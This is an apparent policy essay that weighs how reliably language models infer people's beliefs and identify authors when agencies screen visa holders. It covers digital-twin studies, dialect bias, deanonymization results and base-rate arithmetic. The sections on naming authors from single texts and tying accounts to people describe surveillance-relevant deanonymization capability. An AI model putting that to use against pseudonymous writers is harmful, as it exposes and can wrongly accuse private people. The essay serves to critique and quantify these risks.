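Other researchers give a model a person's answers to some questions, instead of their posts, and ask it to predict the person's answers to others. The result is often called a digital twin. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a widely used dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered 500 questions for the model to read and another 88 for it to predict. Few agencies will ever know that much about a visa applicant, so these studies show roughly what a model can do under very favourable conditions.

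*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins improved on simpler methods, such as giving the model a short persona, but that the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was modest, about as strong as that between height and intelligence. Other studies have found much higher correlations, largely because they compare different things.

One way to measure a model's accuracy is to take a single person and check whether the model's answers rise and fall with that person's answers across many questions. A model can do well on this test by knowing what most people think. For example, almost everyone rates honesty highly and queues poorly, so a model that gives the same typical answers for everyone will look accurate. The other way is to take a single question and check whether the model correctly ranks people by how much they agree. *Digital Twins as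 Funhouse Mirrors* used this second comparison, which is the one that matters for flagging people, because an agency wants to distinguish one student from others.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes the point that simulated people can match a survey's overall percentages without preserving what any particular respondent said. If 30% of real people and 30% of simulated people support a policy, the two groups of supporters could still be almost entirely different people.

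In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models that were told each respondent's party predicted answers better on questions close to party politics, partly because party nearly determines those answers. They were right more than 60% of the time on subjects such as which party is more competent or how well the government is doing, and 40% to 60% of the time on subjects that need more individual judgement, such as the economic outlook. They did worst on questions with a scale from 0 to 10, where an exact match is harder to get by chance. On one question about sovereignty, the language models were right 23.3% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

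Malone and colleagues also gave their nine small models people's earlier votes on Debate.org, which helped only a little. Across 5,775 users, the models averaged a macro F1 score of 50.5 out of 100 with no information about the user, 56.0 with the demographic profile alone, 56.5 with the earlier votes alone and 57.8 with both. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 63.5. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so a current frontier model would probably do better. On political propositions, earlier votes helped little more than the profile did, and sometimes less.

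An example in their paper shows how a guess can turn into a claim. The profile was of a 23-year-old married libertarian who called himself agnostic. He had earlier voted against the idea that humans are God's main focus and in favour of logic over faith. The model predicted that he would not agree that God is needed to explain the universe. That may well be right, but the model's explanation referred to his "established atheism". An official who read only the explanation would think he had said he was an atheist.

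When language models infer personality from a person's writing, the text may add nothing to their accuracy. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts, had the models answer a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person would, and compared the results with the people's real scores. In a control condition, the models answered the questionnaire without any posts. Including the posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more text didn't reliably reduce the error. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed close to average or were accurate at one end of the trait and inaccurate at the other.

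An agency would be looking for people at the extremes. A personality trait isn't a political allegiance, and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the other models in this test are old, so nobody should apply the result directly. The control condition is still worth copying, because if a model gives much the same answer about Ines with and without her comments, the comments aren't the reason for the answer.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites research on a set of behavioural tests in which telling a ready-made chat model to act as a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals. The same research found that training a raw model to be a chat assistant made its behaviour less like people's.

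### Religion, extremism and banned groups

The scores above are mostly for inferring political party, demographic facts and survey answers. The beliefs that lead to penalties are usually different, and there is much less evidence on how accurately models infer them.

Malone and colleagues found that models predicted votes on religious propositions better than votes on any other subject. The models were predicting whether a person would agree with a statement such as "there is a god", and many of the profiles they used already gave the person's religion. The result doesn't show whether a model can tell a Muslim from a Christian, or a devout person from a lapsed one, by reading comments about work and football, and none of the studies above tested that.

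*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* reports that software caught 81% of the quotes that raters had labelled extremist when it had to separate them from centrist ones. The comparable figure for quotes labelled terrorist was 97%. On extremist quotes, the system also had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would score a randomly chosen extremist quote higher than a randomly chosen centrist one about 91% of the time. Catching every extremist quote would have meant accepting a high proportion of false positives. The quotes were also picked for study and sorted into clear categories, whereas most of what any person posts is neither extremist nor centrist because it isn't about politics.

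Slang makes extremist text harder for language models to read. *IYKYK* tested eight models on the coded vocabulary of two extremist communities and found that adding background information to the prompt improved the results substantially. The paper also warns that others could use such tools to profile people unjustly or prosecute them pre-emptively.

Measurements of how well a model identifies supporters of a banned group from their ordinary writing, if any exist, are hard to find. Such a study would be difficult because few supporters would volunteer. Measurements of how well the strongest current models infer unstated beliefs are also hard to find. Timoneda's audit used models from 2026 but gave them the user's views, while Lee and colleagues tested unstated beliefs with models from 2024. An agency that uses a new model to infer support for a banned group or other unstated beliefs can't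 assume that the error rates in these papers will apply. Its error rate could be lower because the model may be considerably better than GPT-4o, or higher because the task is considerably harder than picking between two parties.

### Who gets misread more often

The average error rate can be low even when the rate for a particular group is high. Most measurements of this come from related tasks, such as detecting hate speech or emotion, and none of the studies below gives error rates by group for inferring beliefs. They are still the best available indication of where belief inference would go wrong.

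The clearest case of misreading involves dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection systems on writing with few features of African American English and writing with many. One system, SpanEmo, wrongly detected an emotion in 25% of cases when the writing had few of these features and 60% when it had many. The best-performing models in the study also tended to detect anger and disgust that weren't there in African American English, and to miss joy. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed joy at least 3.5 times as often in African American English as in general American English. The same tendency could affect estimates of a writer's hostility towards a government.

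Some of these errors come from the labels in the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in those datasets were already biased against the dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

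More recent models also make more errors for some groups than others, but differences in wording can explain some of the gap. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM wrongly classified 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, against 3.6% or less for every other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the group, the gap in false positives mostly disappeared, but the gap in missed hate speech remained. This suggests that much of the extra risk of a false flag falls on people who use certain words, whichever group they belong to.

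In the same study, MiniMax, another Chinese model, misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to oppose it, an error close to the one in Ines's case. Its written explanations labeled the text as a quotation but still counted the quoted words against the writer. GPT-4 made a similar mistake several model generations earlier, so some newer models still make it.

Language can also push errors the other way, toward missed cases. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 Bengali posts as hateful, and the models missed about 80% of them on average. They also missed 75% of the posts people had marked as sarcastic. An agency screening Bengali speakers with such a model might flag few people and conclude, without good grounds, that the community was harmless or the model accurate.

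How formal the writing is may matter as well. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the small Llama model scored 0.619 on single Debate.org arguments but 0.534, barely above guessing, on single Reddit texts. GPT-4o dropped only from 0.647 to 0.624. The texts from the two sites also differ in other ways, including their dates and how the researchers determined each user's party, so formality is only one possible explanation.

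Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages from people's conversations with chatbots, removed those in which users had stated their own demographics, and had a model infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's weighted F1, which is like macro F1 but gives larger groups more weight, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

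Within those scores, accuracy varied widely between groups. The model misclassified half of the women as men. It got the nationality wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often labeling them American or British, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A model seems to assume a default kind of person when the evidence is weak, and so misjudges people who differ from that default. If a model inferring political beliefs similarly assumes a default supporter of some cause, it would tend to misjudge people who resemble that supporter in other respects.

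An agency could easily miss these differences if it doesn't calculate error rates for each group separately. Suppose 90% of the people it screens belong to groups with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, and 10% belong to a group with a rate of 10.4%, the two figures from the GLM test. The overall rate would be 4.3%, close to the majority's rate. But among people who don't hold the belief, those in the smaller group would be nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other groups.

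## Whether the writing belongs to the person accused

Even when a model infers a belief correctly, the agency has to know who wrote the text before it can penalize anyone for that belief. In Ines's case, it had a username and needed to identify the person using it. In other cases it may have only an unsigned text, and US immigration authorities have tried to identify anonymous critics. Researchers have measured error rates for both tasks, though mostly on people who write far more than Ines does.

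### Naming an author from a single text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access, and asked who wrote it. The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference never made the reviews public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On 1,258 Reddit comments, where the answer was a username, it was right 31% of the time.

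The prompt asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, so most failures produced a wrong name. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing chatbots on her own unpublished writing. Claude named her from her comments on some schoolwork, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different real writer.

The model's stated confidence separates good guesses from bad ones, but how well it does so depends heavily on the model. These figures from Desai and colleagues cover the public texts they tested (stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments):

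| Model | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Right, among those answers | Wrong name at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29% | 53% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

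Out of 1,000 answers from Fable 5.2, about 250 had a confidence of 25% or more, and about 33 of those were wrong. Three answers were both wrong and very confident. The last column gives highly confident mistakes as a share of all answers, so DeepSeek's 5.1% understates how often its highly confident answers were wrong. DeepSeek was right only 5.4% of the time overall, so even if it had been highly confident every time it was right, nearly half of its highly confident answers would still have been wrong. If an agency switched from Fable 5.2 to a cheap open model and kept the 25% threshold, the share of wrong names would rise from about one in eight to more than nine in ten.

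Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were right. The other 94, nearly a quarter, were apparently wrong all five times.

An operator will struggle to catch such mistakes by reading. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers picking a paper's author from a list of specialists in closely related fields were right 11% of the time, against 42% for language models. Checking the facts in a model's explanation may not help either, because an official would probably find them true even when the name was wrong. Desai and colleagues used web searches to check factual claims that four models had made while explaining their guesses about the conference reviewers. They found support for 96% of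 the claims, but the models named the right reviewer between 5% and 49% of the time.

### Prolific writers and everyone else

A model with no web access can name someone only if it met enough of that person's writing in training, attached to a name or username. Accuracy therefore rises steeply with how much a person has published. Desai and colleagues grouped the Reddit comments by how often the user had posted in the same forum over a year:

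| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 right | Opus 5.5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by authors it had rated as unknown to it.

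Vendors are most likely to advertise the 69% figure, but it has almost no bearing on an ordinary visa holder. Ines would fall in one of the rows for less active users. Even those rows probably overstate the model's performance, because the researchers tested only comments of at least 200 words, and most people's comments are far shorter.

Being unknown to a model protects a person from being found, but it can put other people at risk. If a model has never encountered Ines, it will still name somebody else as the author of what she writes. A careful agency would discard most of these answers for low confidence, but one that limits the model to a list of suspects may get more wrong names. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it to choose from the list. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. But about 16% of the reviews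 were by people who had opted out of the list, so every name the model could choose for those was wrong. An agency that asked which foreign student at a university wrote a pamphlet would get a student's name even if a professor wrote it.

The risk of being wrongly named also varies from person to person. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, tested five older systems that rank possible authors by how closely their writing resembles a text. With one system, one Reddit author appeared in the top ten for other people's texts 39 times as often as expected by chance. People whose writing was closest to the average were most at risk, and they also tended to be harder to match to their own texts. Greater accuracy did not make a system fairer, and the system that performed best on blog posts was the second most uneven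 in how its wrong matches were spread across people.

Accuracy also varies by group. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 11 models could identify who said a quotation, and 10 were most accurate for white people, particularly white men. The test doesn't show who gets blamed when a model is wrong, but it is a reason to also measure how often models wrongly name people from each group.

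### Tying an account to a person

An agency with a username can search the web for someone who fits the account, which works better than asking a model to guess. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names and links from the profiles, their system identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

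Those users had never tried to hide, and the researchers say they were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous people. They argue that this inflates the number of people found but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a well-calibrated system should decline to guess more often on harder accounts. That may be right, but this test couldn't show it, because all 338 users had a page the system could find.

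The system wrongly named about 7% of the people it could have found. Suppose it also wrongly names about 7% of people who have no findable page, and only 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to findable people. It would name about 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly, and would attach a stranger's name to about 67 of the other 900. Fewer than half of its identifications would be right.

In a separate test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues did include 5,000 profiles with no match. They calculated that a strict enough threshold would keep precision at 90% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, while still identifying about 9% of the people who could be found. This estimate is hard to rely on because it must come from a threshold that produced no wrong guesses among the 5,000. Even one would have put precision far below 90% at that match rate. But a system that wrongly names one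 unmatched person in 2,000 would still have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on 5,000 profiles. Run on a million accounts with the same match rate, that system would correctly identify about 9 people and misidentify about 500.

As with single texts, matching works much better when a person has shared more. When Lermen and colleagues matched people's film comments across Reddit forums at 90% precision, they identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

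Older tools worked poorly for the government even when people cooperated. In a 2016 pilot, USCIS asked applicants to volunteer their usernames and ran these through an automated tool. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that the accounts the tool returned did not always match the applicants and officers had to check them by hand. USCIS had set no benchmark for the tool's match confidence, so it could not say what level would count as failure.

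### Wrong records, shared accounts and borrowed words

Official records can point to the wrong person without any AI. In its 2017 report, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees police access to communications data, described a case in which an official left one dot out of a suspect's username. The resulting data led officers to the home of an innocent man, whom they arrested and interviewed. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes a later case in which a member of staff requested the details of the customer using an internet address but selected the year 2019 instead of 2018. In 2019 the address belonged to a different customer, whom officers arrested.

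According to Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals*, public authorities reported 926 errors of all kinds in 2017. The Independent reported that police interviewed or arrested 19 innocent people in 11 of the most serious cases. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts without the total number of requests, but they show that investigators can identify the wrong person even when they use exact identifiers and don't have to guess from writing style. The people affected may not find out why. In the Law Gazette, the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg noted that only eight of the 24 errors that the commissioner classed as serious had led to anyone being notified.

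Even a correct record usually identifies the person who registered an account or pays for a connection, who may not be the writer. Ines's flatmate might post from her laptop, or a stranger who guessed her password might use her account. Several people may run a student society's page under one member's name. Searching by name can also find the wrong person, since a university with thousands of foreign students may well have two with the same name.

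Sometimes only a rumour links the writing to the person accused. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people online credited an associate principal at a Wisconsin primary school with a post calling him a bigot. She hadn't written it, but Mahoning Matters reported that the school district received 800 voicemails about it, some with death threats. A model that read the post would have correctly inferred its author's opinion of Kirk, even though people had named the wrong author.

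AI-drafted text raises a different problem, because the right person may have posted words that the AI chose. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of public journal reviews that a commercial detector classed as human-written, 24% of those it classed as mixed and under 4% of those it classed as AI-written. If a chatbot had written Ines's comments, an agency would therefore usually fail to confirm from their style that they were hers.

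Current models are very good at recognising AI prose. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled one of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written. But recognising AI prose doesn't establish whose opinion a text expresses. The researchers counted a person's text as AI prose even if a model had only polished it, and they left non-English texts out of the false-positive count because some might be machine translations. Ines, writing in her third language, might ask a chatbot to fix her grammar. If it changed "fighters" to "resistance", a belief model could flag her for a word she didn't choose.

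Someone could also forge her style on purpose. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments imitating 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, the model attributed at least one of the two fakes to the user being imitated. It made this mistake for none of the users it neither knew nor had identified. Prolific writers are more exposed to this kind of error, and a confident attribution is weak evidence against anyone whose writing a model knows well enough to copy.

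### Multiplying the steps

In the best case in the confidence table, Fable 5.2 is right about the author 87% of the time. If a belief model's flags are right 80% of the time and errors at the two steps are independent, the chance that the official has both the person and the belief right is 0.87 × 0.80, or about 70%, so nearly one accusation in three would be false. That chance falls to 61% with Opus 5.5 at the identity step, and to about 42% with GPT-6.1 Sol or either Gemini model.

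The errors may not be independent. Short, plain texts probably make it harder both to infer the belief and to identify the author, so the mistakes would overlap and fewer accusations would contain an error. The share of correct accusations would be 80% if every identity error fell on a case where the belief was also wrong, and 67% if the two kinds of error never coincided. Independence therefore matters less here than the two accuracy figures, which are both generous. The 87% comes from a test with many well-known writers, and for Reddit comments a correct answer was only a username, which the agency would still have to link to a person.

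Lee and colleagues found that pooling each user's texts can improve the belief estimate. Pooling does not correct the error when the agency has already tied an account to the wrong person. All of the account's comments then go into that person's file, and the more consistent they are, the stronger the case against that person looks.

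## Base rates: how an accurate model can be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose every account in the agency's files belongs to the right person, and its model flags 80% of the people who hold a belief and 20% of those who don't. GPT-4o did about that well when Lee and colleagues pooled people's non-political Reddit comments, assuming its errors fell equally on Republicans and Democrats. But that test had equal numbers of each. If the agency is looking for supporters of a militant group among foreign students, far fewer than half will be supporters, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of its flags that will be wrong.

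### Counting the flags

In a group of 100,000 people where 1% hold the belief, the model flags 800 of the 1,000 who hold it and 20% of the 99,000 who don't, which is 19,800 people. Only 800 of the 20,600 flags are correct, so precision is 3.9%. The model's error rates are the same as in the test where half the people held the belief, but now there are 99 people without the belief for each person who holds it.

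This table keeps the same model and the same 100,000 people and changes only the base rate:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 18,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% |

A far better model has the same problem at lower base rates. Here it flags 99% of the people who hold the belief and only 1% of the rest, which is much better than any published result for unstated beliefs:

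| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition once a test for it has come back positive:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

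The numerator is the share of the population that the model correctly flags, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

One official count gives a rough idea of how rare the relevant beliefs might be. CBS News' *State Department revokes over 6,000 student visas* (2025) reported that the department had revoked 200 to 300 student visas over "support for terrorism", or around 0.02% of the country's 1.1 million or so foreign students. The figure counts accusations, so it may include students who did not support terrorism and miss others who did. But if 250 of the 1.1 million really were supporters, even the 99% model would wrongly flag about 11,000 students, and only 2.2% of its flags would be right.

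### The same calculation in odds

Working in odds makes the calculation short enough to do without a calculator. At a base rate of 1%, one person holds the belief for every 99 who don't, so the odds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The first model's likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4 out of 103, or 3.9%, as before. Few people reason this way unprompted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even physicians mistake a mammogram's sensitivity for its precision.

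A flag on Ines is therefore some evidence that she supports the group, but it only raises the probability from 1% to 3.9%. For flags to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio has to be larger than the number of people without the belief for each person with it. That number is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

The odds formula also helps in choosing between models, because the odds before the flag are the same whichever model an agency uses. The model with the higher likelihood ratio therefore has the higher precision in every population. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for citations made up by language models, found the same pattern in practice, as the ranking of the tools by precision hardly changed when the base rate of fake citations rose from 1% to 5%. Precision was low, however. At a base rate of 2%, the best independent language model, Google's Gemini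 2.5 Pro, reached only about 16%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 9.

Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of people who do and don't hold a belief can rank models in the opposite order from their precision when the belief is rare. For example, a stricter setting that flags only the model's most confident answers might have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On the balanced test, it classifies 77.5% of people correctly, compared with 80% for the looser setting. But its likelihood ratio is 12, and at a base rate of 1% its precision is 10.8%, compared with 3.9% for the looser setting.

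I do not expect that telling the model how rare the belief is would raise 3.9% precision to a level an official could act on. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested this approach on a different task, choosing which studies belong in a literature review. When Meta's Llama judged studies one at a time, adding the true share of relevant studies to the prompt changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of its decisions, depending on the review, and in no consistent direction. A stronger model might make better use of the number, but even a model that used it perfectly could only become more cautious, since the number adds no information about Ines.

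### The error rate an agency would need

An agency can also start from the precision it wants and solve for the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives this equation in a study of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. With sensitivity at 80%, it allows the following numbers of wrong flags among people who don't hold the belief:

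| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 214 |
| 1% | 1 in 124 | 1 in 2,350 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 23,700 |

Catching more supporters barely loosens the limit on false positives. To reach 95% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, even a model that found every supporter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 19,000 other people. Nearly all of the improvement has to come from wrongly flagging fewer people.

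A rate of 1 in 23,700 is also very hard to verify, because a few wrong reference labels would hide it. Even with perfect labels, the test would need to include a huge number of people who don't hold the belief.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government ran into this problem with lie detectors. The Department of Energy was using polygraph tests to look for spies among its laboratory staff, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence.

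The committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee about 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraphs were worse than this. It then worked out what would happen at two settings:

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
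|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, 0.5% of the people who failed would be spies. The second setting would fail far fewer loyal employees, but 95% of those who failed would still be loyal, and eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

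The same kind of test does well where guilt is common. The National Research Council considered a somewhat weaker polygraph, one that catches half of all liars. It calculated that if half of those tested were guilty, about 81% of the people who failed would be guilty. If the test were used to screen a workforce in which 1 in 1,000 was guilty, only 0.4% of those who failed would be. Both figures imply a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, almost the same as the 80%/20% belief model's. The committee found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms for each liar caught far more than accuracy or threshold did.

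The committee's exact numbers depend on a simplified model of how such tests behave. It warned against taking them literally but expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any realistic alternative model. It also said its conclusions applied to any other diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy.

According to the committee, doctors screen for rare diseases when the test is far more accurate than a polygraph, or when a better, usually more expensive, follow-up test can separate true positives from false ones. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised agencies that insisted on screening to use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Belief inference may also lack a good follow-up test. An official can interview Ines, but a real supporter and a wrongly flagged student would both deny supporting the group.

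### Screening only people who are already under suspicion

A sensible agency would not screen at random. If it runs the model only on people it already has some reason to suspect, the base rate goes up and so does precision. In the polygraph example, a higher base rate raised precision from 0.4% to 81%.

The computer scientists Jensen, Rattigan and Blau developed this reply in 2003, when the US Defense Department was researching ways to find terrorists in commercial and government records. In *Information Awareness*, they argued that critics naively pictured such systems as a program that looks once at each person in isolation and answers yes or no. A realistic system would rank people by score, collect more data on those near the top, and use the links between people to revise the scores. This greatly improved accuracy in their simulation, though they called the simulation illustrative and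 said they weren't defending any particular system.

Screening in several stages works because each stage raises the base rate for the next. Suppose the belief model raises the odds on Ines from 1:99 to 4:99. A second check with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise them to 80:99, a probability of 45%, and an equally strong third check would raise the probability to 94%. But the odds multiply this way only if the checks' errors are independent. If the second check is another model reading the same forty comments, it will probably misread the same mocked slogan, so a second positive result adds very little. Bank records or a witness would be an independent check. Links between people are also better evidence of a plot than of a belief, because plotters have to contact one another and people who share an opinion don't. If the system used links, a wrong flag on Ines could raise her friends' scores.

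Prior suspicion also has to be fairly accurate for the model to be useful. For 95% precision, the odds that a flagged person holds the belief must be 19 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds before the flag must be 4.75 to 1, so 83% of suspects must hold the belief. An agency with suspicions that reliable would have little need for a model. The 99% model would reach the same precision with suspicions that are right only 16% of the time, so prior suspicion becomes a much stronger reply as models improve.

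US policy has been moving toward broader screening. *Trump administration vetting all 55 million U.S. visa holders in growing crackdown* (Matthew Lee, Associated Press, 2025) reported that all visa holders are subject to "continuous vetting" and that the reviews will include their social media accounts. The process had at first focused mainly on students involved in what the government saw as pro-Palestinian or anti-Israel activity. Widening it to 55 million people, including tourists, almost certainly lowered the base rate.

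### When nobody knows the base rate

No one has counted how many foreign students support a banned group, so a defender of screening could say that calculations based on invented base rates prove nothing about a real programme.

An upper limit is often enough, however. The right flags can't outnumber the people who hold the belief, so

precision ≤ base rate ÷ share of people flagged

If a model flags 5% of visa holders and at most 1% support the group, as the agency's own experts estimate, then at least four in five flags are wrong. The agency can work this out from the number of people flagged and an honest upper estimate of the number of supporters, without testing the model on people whose beliefs are known. The National Research Council reasoned this way about spies. It said that base rates in screening are never known but can be roughly bounded, and that major threats would be far below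 1% of security staff even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported.

*Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, proposed a similar count for software that picks out suspicious phone calls. Run the software on a large number of real messages without recording them, see how many it would flag, and adjust the threshold if the number is huge. The post acknowledged that most flagged messages would be innocent. In its example, ten of a million messages are criminal and the program misjudges 0.1% of the innocent ones, so about 1% of its flags are right. It argued that listening to ten innocent conversations might still be justified if an eleventh helped stop a serious crime. The argument is much weaker when the result is cancelling ten innocent people's visas rather than listening to their conversations.

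The post also suggested that agencies might learn the false-positive rate by following up on flags. One reader objected that agencies would learn only which messages still seemed suspicious on a second look, and investigators who trust the software will tend to find what they expect.

Working backwards from the number of flags to the base rate is also possible in principle:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

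Suppose a model flags 80% of the people who hold a belief and 20% of those who don't. If it flags 20.6% of a population, the formula gives a base rate of 1%. If the true false-positive rate is 19%, the same 20.6% implies a base rate of 2.6%, and if it is 21%, the formula gives a negative number. To estimate how common a belief is when only 1% of people hold it, an agency would have to know its false-positive rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and the labels are rarely good enough for that.

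### Choosing the comparison group

Ines is a foreign student, a Tunisian, a person who wrote about the war, and one of a much smaller number of people who quoted the militants' slogan. Each of these groups has its own base rate, so the probability that she supports the militants depends on which one the official starts from. Statisticians call this the choice of reference class, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use.

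An agency has to measure the model's error rates in the same group that supplies the base rate. Suppose an official chooses the narrowest group, people who quoted the slogan, and 10% of them support the militants. Starting from 10% and applying the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 31%, but this counts the slogan twice, once to put Ines in the group and again through the model, which flagged her largely because of it. Everyone in the group has used the slogan, so it can't help the model tell them apart, and the model's likelihood ratio within the group might be only 1.5. The probability would then be 14%.

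Suppose an agency assumes a base rate of 0.1% for one country and 2% for another. A student from each country writes identical comments, and the model flags both. The probability that the flag is correct is 0.4% for the first student and 7.5% for the second, only because their nationalities differ. If the assumed rates were correct, this would be sound statistics, but many people would still object to penalising one student and not the other for the same words. If the agency has never measured the rates, it is using a guess about a country as evidence against an individual.

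The agency also chooses how widely to define the belief. The National Research Council noted that leaking classified information, including through pillow talk, is probably far more common than espionage, so the same polygraph would do better at finding leakers. Similarly, a model that looks for people who bitterly oppose a war will have much higher precision than one that looks for supporters of a militant group. An agency could make its precision look respectable by widening the category to include a common view that people are entitled to hold.

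### Scanning the same people every month

Continuous vetting gives the model a new chance to be wrong at every scan. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is far better than anyone has shown for this task, the share of innocent people flagged at least once over 24 monthly scans stays at 0.1% if the model makes the same mistakes every month, but rises to 1 − 0.999²⁴, or about 2.4%, if each month's errors are independent. Among 55 million visa holders, that is between 55,000 and about 1.3 million people.

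Repeated scans lower precision. At a base rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, one scan of 100,000 people correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags about 100, a precision of 44%. After 24 scans with independent errors, about 2,370 people would have been wrongly flagged and at most 100 correctly flagged, so precision would be at most about 4%.

In an open letter to Congress, the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned that monthly scans of the whole population with a 0.1% error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues replied that errors in different months are probably related, and that assuming otherwise could inflate the total as much as tenfold.

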